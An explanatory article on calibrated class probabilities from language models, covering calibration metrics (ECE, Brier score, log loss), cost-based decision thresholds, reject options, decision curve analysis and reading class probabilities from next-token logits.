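# Calibrated class probabilities from language models for high-stakes decisions

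## What is a calibrated probability, and how is it checked?

A classifier sorts cases into classes from a fixed list. A bank might use one to separate loan applicants who will repay from those who will default, and a hospital might use one to find patients with sepsis. Many classifiers output a label and also a probability for each class, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the probabilities for all the classes add up to 1. A class probability is calibrated if it matches how often the class is correct, so that about 80% of the cases given 0.8 belong to the class. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in 1950. Calibration matters for language models because people now use them to assess risks and sort cases, and the fluency of an answer doesn't indicate how likely it is to be right.

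The outcome may be a future event, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, or an existing fact that nobody has established yet, such as whether a set of accounts contains fraud. The textbook chapter *Classification* stresses that in both cases classification relies on a pattern in a particular population, and that this pattern may not hold in another.

### Two routes to a class probability

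The older approach starts from labelled cases, such as past applicants with a record of who repaid. A learning algorithm fits a function that turns the facts about a case (its features) into a score that matches the recorded outcomes reasonably well. Ideally, a lookup table would give the share of cases with each combination of features that belong to the class. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so no dataset can fill that table and the algorithm has to approximate it. A score also need not be a probability. *Classification* gives the example of body mass index. A doctor could use it as a score for diabetes risk, with 30 as the cut-off, but an index of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of diabetes.

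The newer method needs no labelled cases. Someone describes the case in words, adds a question and the possible answers, and gives this text (the prompt) to a language model. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, did this with US census records. Their prompt described a survey respondent, asked whether the person's income was below or above $50,000, and offered the two answers as options A and B.

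To see how a number comes out of that, a few terms are necessary. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a raw score for every token that could come next, and this raw score is the token's logit. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of token k and the sum runs over all the candidates. Only the differences between logits matter. If A and B are the only candidates and A's logit is 2.2 higher, A gets a probability of 0.90; a lead of 0.4 gives it 0.60. Softmax outputs are always positive and always add up to 1, so they look like probabilities whatever numbers went in. Nothing in the formula makes them calibrated.

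The two main kinds of language model are base models and instruction-tuned models. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow requests, as they have with most chatbots. This further training also changes the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

### A property of populations

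Write Y = 1 for a case that belongs to the class and r for a score. A system is calibrated over a population if, for every score r that it outputs,

P(Y = 1 | score = r) = r

In words: collect all the cases with the score r, and a share r of them must belong to the class.

Suppose a system screens 200 messages for unsafe content. It gives 100 of them a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, and human reviewers later find that 70 are. It gives the other 100 a probability of 0.6, and the reviewers find that 60 are unsafe. The score of 0.6 is calibrated, but the score of 0.9 is 20 percentage points too high.

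Calibration can't be checked on a single message. A message with a score of 0.6 is either unsafe or it isn't, and neither result would show that 0.6 was wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody knows in advance which of its answers are right.

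A score can be calibrated over a whole population but not within its subgroups. The 100 messages at 0.6 might consist of 50 in English, of which 45 are unsafe, and 50 in Polish, of which 15 are. The score then matches the unsafe rate for all 100 messages, but the rate is 0.9 for the English messages and 0.3 for the Polish ones. Cruz and colleagues note that definitions of fairness often require the equation to hold within each subgroup as well. The strictest version of this requirement is that the predicted risk be correct for every possible combination of features. In *Calibration*, a 2019 paper on medical risk models, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues call this strong calibration and regard it as a utopian goal.

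Whether a score is calibrated also depends on the population, and the same score generally cannot be calibrated for two populations at once. A model developed where a disease is common may overestimate risk where the disease is rarer. A trained classifier's population is implicitly set by its training data, but a prompt has to specify one, which is why Cruz and colleagues told their models that the respondent came from a survey of US residents in 2018.

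A calibrated system can also be useless. Of the 200 messages, 130 are unsafe, a base rate of 65%. A system that gave every message a probability of 0.65, regardless of its content, would be perfectly calibrated but would not help decide which messages to remove.

What that system lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to the cases that belong to the class than to those that don't. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases that a system catches against the share of negative cases that it flags by mistake, as the cut-off for flagging moves from high to low. The area has a simpler reading, as the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, with ties counting half:

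AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Random guessing gets an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The 130 unsafe and 70 safe messages form 9,100 pairs. The unsafe message has the higher score in 2,800 of them and the scores tie in 4,500. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 5,050 / 9,100, or about 0.555, which is poor. Replacing the score 0.9 with the correct 0.7 does not change the AUROC, because the order of the messages stays the same.

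A model can therefore discriminate well and still give bad probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison, on two million British patients, of two models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. Choosing the model with the higher AUROC would have meant treating almost twice as many men. At the customary cut-off of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and QRISK2-2011 would select 110.

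### Uncertainty in the outcome and uncertainty in the model

Two loan applicants can have the same income, job and credit history, yet one repays and the other does not. No model can tell them apart from those facts, so the best possible answer is an intermediate probability. This is outcome uncertainty, also known as aleatoric uncertainty. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from information the model lacks, and more training data or the right document would help reduce it. If a model splits its probability between two cities when asked for the capital of a small country, that is only model uncertainty, because the question has a definite answer.

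How much of the uncertainty is outcome uncertainty depends on which facts are available. A further blood test can settle a diagnosis that the symptoms left open. Cruz and colleagues point out that prompts with fewer features leave more outcome uncertainty, which is why they chose census questions. Most tests of language models consist of questions with one right answer, so a model that reliably answers correctly can be calibrated by being confident every time. But even the best predictor of a person's income, given only a few facts about them, would often have to give a probability well short of 1, and questions with one right answer don't test whether a model can do this.

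A calibration measure cannot show whether a score reflects ambiguous messages or a model that classifies them badly. In either case, a score of 0.6 is calibrated if 60% of the messages given that score are positive. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the two problems need different remedies, since looking up more information helps against model uncertainty but does little for a case that is ambiguous in itself.

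### Putting numbers on it

The simplest check is a reliability diagram, which sorts cases into bins of similar score and plots each bin's observed share of positive cases against its average score. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. The 200 messages yield one point on the diagonal, at 0.6, and one well below it, where the score is 0.9 and the observed share is 0.7. Points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high. If the scores are a model's confidence in its own answers, the model is overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used such diagrams to compare a small, older image classifier with a much deeper one. The deep network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy, while the small network's points stayed close to the diagonal. A reliability diagram does not show how many cases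 each point represents, so it needs a histogram of the scores beside it.

The expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number. It averages the distances from the diagonal, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |yₘ − pₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, N the total, yₘ the share of cases in the bin that belong to the class, and pₘ their average score. For the messages, the formula gives ½ · |0.70 − 0.90| + ½ · |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10. A stricter variant, the maximum calibration error, takes the largest gap, here 0.20, instead of the average. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses.

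The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability pᵢ for each case and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 or 0:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

At a score of 0.9, each unsafe message adds 0.01 to the sum and each safe one adds 0.81, so the first hundred messages average 0.25. The second hundred average 0.24, which makes the overall average 0.245. If the system had given the first hundred a score of 0.7, they would average 0.21 and the overall average would fall to 0.225.

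Log loss, which also goes by the names cross-entropy and negative log-likelihood, looks only at the probability that the system gave to the class that turned out to be the true one:

Log loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln(probability given to the true class of case i)

Lower is better for both. The table compares the original scores with the corrected ones and with those of the system that gives every message the base rate.

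| Scores given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.719 | 0.555 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 for every message | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 0.5 |

The original system does worse than the constant one on both the Brier score and log loss, even though it ranks the messages better. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, recommend routinely making this comparison by dividing a system's score by that of the best constant prediction. If the ratio is above 1, the developer should recalibrate the system or discard it. The ratio of Brier scores is about 1.08 for the original scores and 0.99 after the correction, which changes only one number. The corrected system is only slightly better than the constant prediction because its discrimination is so weak.

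### Where ECE misleads

ECE is the measure that most papers on machine learning report, but it has well-documented faults, including that it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose instead that 80 of the 100 messages at 0.6 had been unsafe. The score of 0.6 would then be 0.2 too low and the other score 0.2 too high. With ten bins of equal width, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.20. With only two bins, split at 0.5, they share a bin in which the average score and the observed share are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero.

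Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, given unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error through this kind of cancellation but can never add any. They constructed cases in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In a real image classifier, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. The number of bins matters much less when the error is large. *Beyond the Final Layer*, a 2025 study of multilingual question answering, tested Meta's Llama 3 with 5 to 25 bins and found that the error outside English stayed near 23% with 10 or more bins.

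Small samples, in contrast, make ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 20 cases in a bin the score 0.7, the number that belong to the class will often differ from 14, and the observed share will miss 0.7 by about 0.08 on average. ECE takes absolute values, so these chance misses add up across bins instead of cancelling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier, drew 200 cases at a time, and found that the standard ECE was systematically large even though the true error was zero. When they simulated miscalibration, detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) reports that when data are scarce, a perfectly calibrated model can even score worse than a mediocre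 one. ECE figures from test sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

The 200 messages are less affected by this problem because they have only two distinct scores, with 100 messages at each. If the true rate in the first group were 0.9, finding only 70 unsafe messages would be almost impossible. We can be less sure that the score of 0.6 is calibrated, even though it matches the observed rate exactly, because 60 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7.

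For a better estimate, Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of cases, and a method that keeps adding bins for as long as the observed shares rise with the score. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method for all its measurements. However, in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) restate a proof that if scores vary continuously, no formula can estimate the calibration error accurately for every possible population, however many cases there are. Every estimator therefore needs some assumption, typically that the gap between score and frequency does not change sharply from one score to the next. Their own estimator sorts the cases by score, subtracts each score from its outcome, multiplies each difference by its neighbour's, and averages the products. This average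 tends to zero for a calibrated system, and its expected value never exceeds the true squared error. The method does not require choosing bins.

The ECE can also be small when the predicted probabilities of rare events are wrong by a large factor. If a system assigns a probability of 0.001 to events that occur one time in a hundred, its estimate is ten times too low but adds only 0.009 to the ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this dependence on scale among the measure's disadvantages. It is a serious disadvantage when the rare event is the harmful one.

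With more than two classes, the usual version of ECE checks only the probability of the top class. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, 10% of an aggressive cancer and 40% of one of many other conditions. The 10% may well matter most to the patient, but the usual ECE leaves it out. A separate calibration check for each class would cover it, as would log loss, or the Brier score if its squared differences are averaged over all the classes.

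The constant prediction in the last row of the table has an ECE of zero but contains no information about any message. *JUCAL* (2026) warns that uninformative models can minimise ECE trivially in this way. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) observes that a milder form of the problem occurs whenever accuracy is high. A model that is right 97% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence doesn't help find the 3% of errors.

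The Brier score is immune to this trick, and a line of algebra shows why. Suppose that a case belongs to the class with true probability q and the system gives it p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so the system gets its best expected score only by giving the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and log loss is another example. For the messages, q is 0.7 in one group and 0.6 in the other. A constant prediction of 0.65 is off by 0.05 in each group, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected score per message, the difference between 0.225 and 0.2275. ECE does not reflect this increase because it pools the two groups before comparing predictions with outcomes, so the errors cancel.

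Brier scores from different tasks aren't comparable, because the term q(1 − q) varies with the task. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3's answers in Chinese had the worst ECE of any language, about 42%, but one of the best Brier scores outside English. The model got nearly every answer wrong, so q was close to zero, and so was q(1 − q). Ferrer and Ramos propose dividing the Brier score by that of the best constant prediction, which guards against such misreadings.

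Of the two proper scores, Ferrer and Ramos prefer log loss for high-stakes uses. If the model gave the true class a probability of 0.01, the case adds 0.980 to the Brier sum; at 0.001, it adds only slightly more, 0.998. The same change raises log loss from 4.6 to 6.9, and log loss is infinite at a probability of zero. That sensitivity is worth having when a decision depends on whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, even if a single badly wrong probability can then dominate the average.

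Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures should not be used to judge a finished system. A proper score already penalizes both miscalibration and weak discrimination, and a somewhat overconfident system that discriminates well can support better decisions than a calibrated one that doesn't. They would use calibration measures only during development, to check whether a correction is worth fitting. This seems right for choosing between two systems, but less convincing when people read the probability directly. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples who want to know their chance of a live birth after fertility treatment. An average score over thousands of patients does not show whether about 40% of couples given a 40% chance go on to have a live birth. A reliability diagram comes much closer to showing this.

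In practice, many evaluations include neither. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which covers tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, finds that AUROC is the dominant measure and that calibration often goes unexamined. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on recent releases from nine families of language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports for each family gave results on dozens of benchmarks but did not report calibration.

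## Why does a high-stakes decision need a probability and not just a label?

A label gives the most probable class but not its probability. This is often too little to act on, because the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Giving antibiotics to a patient who turns out not to have sepsis usually does little harm, but a septic patient who is sent home may die. It can therefore be right to treat someone who probably doesn't have sepsis, and the label "no sepsis" doesn't distinguish a patient with a 1% risk from one with a 40% risk.

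### How costs set the threshold

Suppose there are two options, to act or not to act, and correct decisions cost nothing. Acting on a case outside the class is a false positive and costs C_FP. Failing to act on a case that belongs to the class is a false negative and costs C_FN. If the case belongs to the class with probability p, the expected costs are

acting: (1 − p) · C_FP

not acting: p · C_FN

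Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general threshold that also allows for the costs and benefits of correct decisions. C_FP is then how much worse acting is than not acting on a case outside the class, and C_FN is how much worse not acting is than acting on a case inside it. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so they can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, as long as both are in the same unit.

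If a screening programme assigns a loss of 20 to a miss and 1 to a false alarm, it should act whenever the probability of illness is above 1/21, or about 0.048. A patient with a 10% risk is nine times as likely to be healthy as ill, but acting has an expected loss of 0.9, compared with 2 for not acting. If both errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5 and the best decision would follow the more likely class, so acting on the top label amounts to assuming that all errors are equally bad.

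With more than two classes, the rule is to choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. A decision's expected loss is the sum of its losses under each possible true class, each multiplied by the probability of that class, so the rule needs the probability of every class. The patient in the earlier example has a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, so the top label is "benign". But if missing the aggressive cancer has a loss of 20 and further tests have a loss of 1, the 10% chance is enough to justify the tests, because 10% of 20 is 2.

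### Costs that vary from case to case

Even when a developer knows the costs in advance, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and computing the decision from the probabilities afterwards. The developer could instead build the threshold into the classifier and have it output a label, and Elkan gives a formula for doing this by changing the mix of training cases. In the screening example, a learning method that normally cuts at 0.5 would train on all the ill patients but only a twentieth of the healthy ones. But Elkan found that such rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers produced by two standard methods of the time.

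A built-in threshold has a more lasting problem, which is that the costs can differ for every case. Elkan's example is a bank that decides whether to approve card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses the bank x, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of x. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which the example counts as a loss of $20, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Refusal is then the better choice if the probability of fraud exceeds

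(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

| Size of payment | Refuse if the probability of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| $10 | 0.40 |
| $100 | 0.15 |
| $1,000 | 0.04 |

A $1,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud is very likely legitimate, but on these figures the bank should still refuse it. It should approve a $10 payment with the same chance of fraud. Both payments would get the same label, so the label alone could not lead to both decisions.

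The harm from each kind of error also differs between people. In prostate cancer screening, doctors use the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) to identify men who may need a biopsy, but only a small proportion of these men have the high-grade cancer that benefits from early treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) contrasts a patient with school-age children, who wants any lethal cancer found early, with an older patient whose doctor doubts that early detection would help. The same risk can justify a biopsy for the younger man but not for the older one.

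The threshold formula can also be used in reverse, to infer how someone weighs the harms from the risk at which they would act. People may find it easier to name that risk than to put a number on the harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four.

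### What a wrong probability costs

The threshold is useful only if the probabilities are right. Suppose the screening model gives 1,000 patients a probability of 0.01, but 10% of them are ill. Since 0.01 is below the threshold of 0.048, the programme acts on none of them. It misses 100 ill patients, for a total loss of 2,000 at 20 each. Acting on all 1,000 would have caused 900 false alarms, for a total loss of 900 at 1 each, so the wrong probability adds 1,100 to the loss.

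The model may still rank patients perfectly. These 1,000 patients could be one of several risk groups, and if the model's probabilities were all a tenth of what they should be, the order of the groups would be unchanged. Vickers and colleagues describe the harm that the same error could do in prostate screening, where a man with a 40% risk of high-grade cancer is told that his risk is 4% and declines the biopsy.

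Not every calibration error does damage. If the model gives a patient 0.3 and the true risk is 0.6, the programme acts either way and loses nothing. An error matters only when it puts the score on the wrong side of the threshold, and the loss per patient is then

(C_FP + C_FN) · |true risk − threshold|

For the 1,000 patients, this is 21 · (0.10 − 0.048), or 1.1 each. The screening programme therefore needs accurate probabilities mainly around 0.05, where an error of a few percentage points can change the decision. A low calibration error over the whole range is little evidence of accuracy there, especially if most patients' scores are not near 0.05.

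### A third option

Suppose the programme can now also pass a case to a human reviewer who is always right, and that each review carries a loss of 0.5. (A later section discusses how real reviewers perform.) The expected loss is then 20p for releasing the patient without further action, 0.5 for review, and 1 − p for acting.

| Probability of illness | Release | Review | Act | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
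| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.99 | Release |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Review |
| 0.40 | 8.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Review |
| 0.60 | 12.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Act |

Releasing costs less than review when 20p < 0.5, which means p is below 0.025. Acting costs less than review when 1 − p < 0.5, which means p is above 0.5. Between 0.025 and 0.5, the case should go to the reviewer. In general, if a review costs R, the two cut-offs are R / C_FN and 1 − R / C_FP. As R rises, the cut-offs move closer together, and they meet at the old threshold of 0.048 when R is about 0.95. If R is higher than that, review is never worthwhile.

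The review option increases the extra cost of using the wrong score of 0.01. With the correct probability of 0.10, the programme would send all 1,000 patients to the reviewer, at a total cost of 500. With 0.01, it still releases them, at a total cost of 2,000.

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out this kind of rule in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. The paper, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, is in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow assigned a loss to every combination of true character and decision, including the decision to reject, which leaves the character unread. The loss had to be larger for a misreading than for a rejection, and larger for a rejection than for a correct reading. Different misreadings could have different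 losses, since reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. The machine computes the expected loss of each decision and chooses the decision with the smallest.

Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is now the usual reference for the reject option. In the simplest case, every error has a loss of 1 and every rejection a loss of c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes: predict the negative class if p is below c, predict the positive class if p is above 1 − c, and reject in between. With c = 0.2, the system decides on its own only when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If c is 0.5 or more, rejecting is never better than predicting the more likely class. Most benchmarks for language models fall in this range, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense,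 because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

The 1970 paper also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. If the system slightly lowers the chance of error it accepts, the newly rejected cases all have a chance of error close to the old limit, so the drop in errors can be calculated without knowing any correct answers. But this works only if the probabilities are right. Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell later tested the idea with probabilities from a fitted model and found that the calculation underestimated the true error. When a system's probabilities are overconfident, it rejects too few cases and the error rate calculated from them is too low.

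A second limit of Chow's rule is that it deals only with ambiguity. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases where the model cannot separate the classes, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike anything in the training data. A broken sensor or a deliberately misleading input can produce a case far from the training data that still gets a probability of 0.99. The paper describes separate filters that catch such cases before the classifier handles them.

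### Scoring a model at the threshold in use

Medicine has a measure that scores a model by the decisions it leads to. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, start from the threshold probability t at which a patient would choose treatment, and use it to weigh the two kinds of error. The result is the net benefit:

Net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) · t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, TP is the number of ill patients the model selects for treatment, and FP is the number of healthy patients it selects. The factor t / (1 − t) is the odds at the threshold and equals C_FP / C_FN. It converts false positives into the number of true positives that would offset them. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to selecting 7 ill patients and no healthy ones out of every 100 patients.

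In the screening example the factor is 1/20. Acting on all 1,000 patients has a net benefit of 0.1 − 0.9/20 = 0.055. Following the model means acting on none of them, which always has a net benefit of zero. Net benefit is another form of expected cost, since the cost per patient is C_FN times the base rate minus the net benefit. Acting on everyone therefore has an expected cost of 20 · (0.1 − 0.055) = 0.9 per patient.

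A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over the range of thresholds that patients and doctors might reasonably hold, alongside lines for treating everyone and treating no one. A model is worth using if its line is the highest across that whole range. Vickers and colleagues work through a hypothetical study of men with raised PSA, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. At a threshold of 10%, meaning a doctor would accept up to ten biopsies to find one such cancer, using a prediction model would be equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer. They also warn against picking the threshold from the curve, since the range has to be set from the harms of missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies before anyone looks at where the model does well.

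A model can have a lower net benefit than treating everyone. Vickers and colleagues cite a study of prostate risk calculators in which one model did worse than taking a biopsy from every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer. The study compared two models, and a later paper on confidence intervals, also titled *Decision curve analysis*, reports that the one with the better AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. The other was better calibrated, so neither AUROC nor calibration was enough to choose between them.

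Correcting the probabilities can raise net benefit substantially. *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma* reports on a model that predicts a chemical marker in brain tumours from scans. At a threshold of 0.575, its net benefit on the test set was 0.143 before correction and 0.264 after. The correction fits a smooth curve from scores to outcomes. Compared with treating everyone, the number of unnecessary interventions avoided rose from 4.5 to 13.6 per 100 patients. This is one model at one threshold, and the gain depends on how many patients' scores the correction moves across the threshold.

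Net benefit is related to the Brier score. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* that a proper scoring rule measures the loss from decisions that someone would make by trusting the probabilities. With two classes, let a false positive have loss t and a false negative 1 − t, so that the decision threshold is t. Suppose a system gives the positive class probability p. If the true class is positive, the loss is 1 − t at every threshold above p, and integrating over those thresholds gives (1 − p)² / 2. If the true class is negative, the loss is t at every threshold below p, and the integral is p² / 2. The Brier score is therefore twice the loss averaged evenly over all thresholds.

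That makes it a sensible choice when a developer doesn't know how users will weigh false positives against false negatives. But a screening programme that will only use thresholds below 0.1 would never apply nine-tenths of the thresholds in that average, so it should also look at net benefit within its own range.

### Who sets the costs and who bears them

This reasoning takes as given how bad each error is, but somebody has to decide that. With a prostate biopsy, either error harms the same man. He risks a missed cancer if he declines, and an invasive, painful procedure that can cause sepsis if he accepts, so it makes sense to ask him for his threshold.

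In lending, the costs usually include only the bank's. A well-known set of German loan records comes with a cost of 5 for approving a customer who defaults and 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid. With these costs, the bank should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above one in six. Elkan criticises the figures because they don't measure everything from the same baseline. They include the profit the bank forgoes by refusing a good customer, but omit the profit it makes by approving one. This error distorts the totals but doesn't change the threshold. Including the applicant's costs does change it. If a refusal costs a creditworthy applicant as much as it costs the bank, the 1 becomes a 2 and the threshold rises to two in seven, or about 29%.

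The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how badly errors can hurt people whose losses the decision-maker neglects. The tax authority used a risk-scoring model to select claims for checks. Over several years, the authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments from them. The model was only one of several causes of the scandal, over which the government resigned in January 2021. A false positive wasted one of the authority's checks but left some families in debt for years. Similarly, a platform that moderates content sets the threshold for removal but bears little of the harm to authors whose posts it wrongly removes or to people targeted by threats it leaves online.

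Existing rules deal with this mainly by requiring disclosure and human oversight. The European Union's 2024 AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Article 15 requires such systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Providers must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret and override its output. The Act does not prescribe a metric, so a provider could apparently declare an AUROC, which would be the same even if every probability were ten times too low. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated content moderation tools.

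In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices report performance with confidence intervals and break it down by patient subgroup. A confidence interval around a device's sensitivity shows how precisely a study measured that sensitivity, not how likely a particular patient is to be ill. None of these texts makes a calibrated probability for each case a general requirement.

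### When a label is enough

Some decisions need only a label. Estienne and colleagues note that if every error is equally harmful and the system must decide every case, the best decision is the class with the highest probability. The size of that probability doesn't affect the decision. A news site that sorts articles into topics is probably close to this case, so its developer can compare models by accuracy and ignore calibration.

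The argument partly applies to cases with unequal costs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that Chow's rule never uses the exact probability. With c = 0.2, it does not matter whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8, and a system can learn to place cases in the three zones without estimating p. Elkan similarly suggests finding the best cut-off on the scores by experiment when a classifier's probabilities are too extreme but its ranking tends to be correct. In the screening example, with every probability a tenth of its proper value, that cut-off would be about 0.005.

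Both approaches need labelled cases, and both tie the system to one set of trade-offs. If the price of a review doubles, or a hospital with different priorities adopts the system, someone has to repeat the work. With calibrated probabilities, they only need to recompute the cut-offs. The case for probabilities is therefore strongest where the trade-offs vary between cases or users, or are unknown when the system is built. This is normal for a general-purpose language model, which thousands of organisations use for different decisions.

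A more basic objection is that even a perfectly calibrated risk does not show whether an intervention would help. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only for people with a risk above 10%, because at that risk it prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients, which equals the rate of side effects. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. The same risk of a heart attack can therefore lead to different decisions, depending on the drug's effect.

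Using a single threshold also assumes that the drug works equally well for everyone. Two patients may each have a 20% risk, and both would get the drug under the rule, even if it treats the cause of only one patient's risk. Some models avoid this problem by predicting how much the drug would reduce each patient's risk instead of the risk itself, and Vickers and colleagues mention a version of decision curve analysis for them. These predictions are harder to check, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment.

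## How are class probabilities read from a model's next-token scores?

Applying a cost threshold requires a probability for each class. If each class has its own token, a softmax over the logits of those tokens at the end of the prompt gives these probabilities without generating an answer. Researchers have long used this method, called the label readout, to score models on multiple-choice tests.

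### The readout step by step

Suppose a platform wants to sort messages into safe, harassment and threat. A program writes the message into a prompt, adds the question and the options "A. Safe", "B. Harassment" and "C. Threat", and asks for the letter only. The prompt ends exactly where the answer would begin. The program then runs the model over this text once, in a single forward pass, and picks out the logits of the tokens A, B and C at the last position. With K options, the probability of option k is the usual softmax, but taken over the K letters alone instead of the whole vocabulary:

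pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), with j running from 1 to K

where zₖ is the logit of the k-th letter. With invented logits of 18, 17 and 16, the calculation is:

| Option | Logit | exp(logit − 18) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Safe | 18 | 1.000 | 0.665 |
| B. Harassment | 17 | 0.368 | 0.245 |
| C. Threat | 16 | 0.135 | 0.090 |

Subtracting 18 from every logit keeps the numbers small and doesn't affect the result.

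Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, applied this method to ordinary open models to see whether they could match Jev, a commercial decision model. They put the case, the question and the options into one structured message and switched off the model's reasoning. The model represents the text up to the last position as a vector, and multiplies that vector by a token's row of weights to get the token's logit. The readout therefore needs only the rows for the sixteen option letters, A to P. For longer lists, their software splits up to 256 options into groups of at most 16, then compares the group winners in a final round, but they have not evaluated this mode systematically.

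Numbered options work about as well as letters. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 80.5 with numbers and 79.6 with letters on a 100-point scale that combines accuracy and calibration. But numbers need several passes through the model, one for each digit and another to check that the number has ended, since a 1 could be the start of 12.

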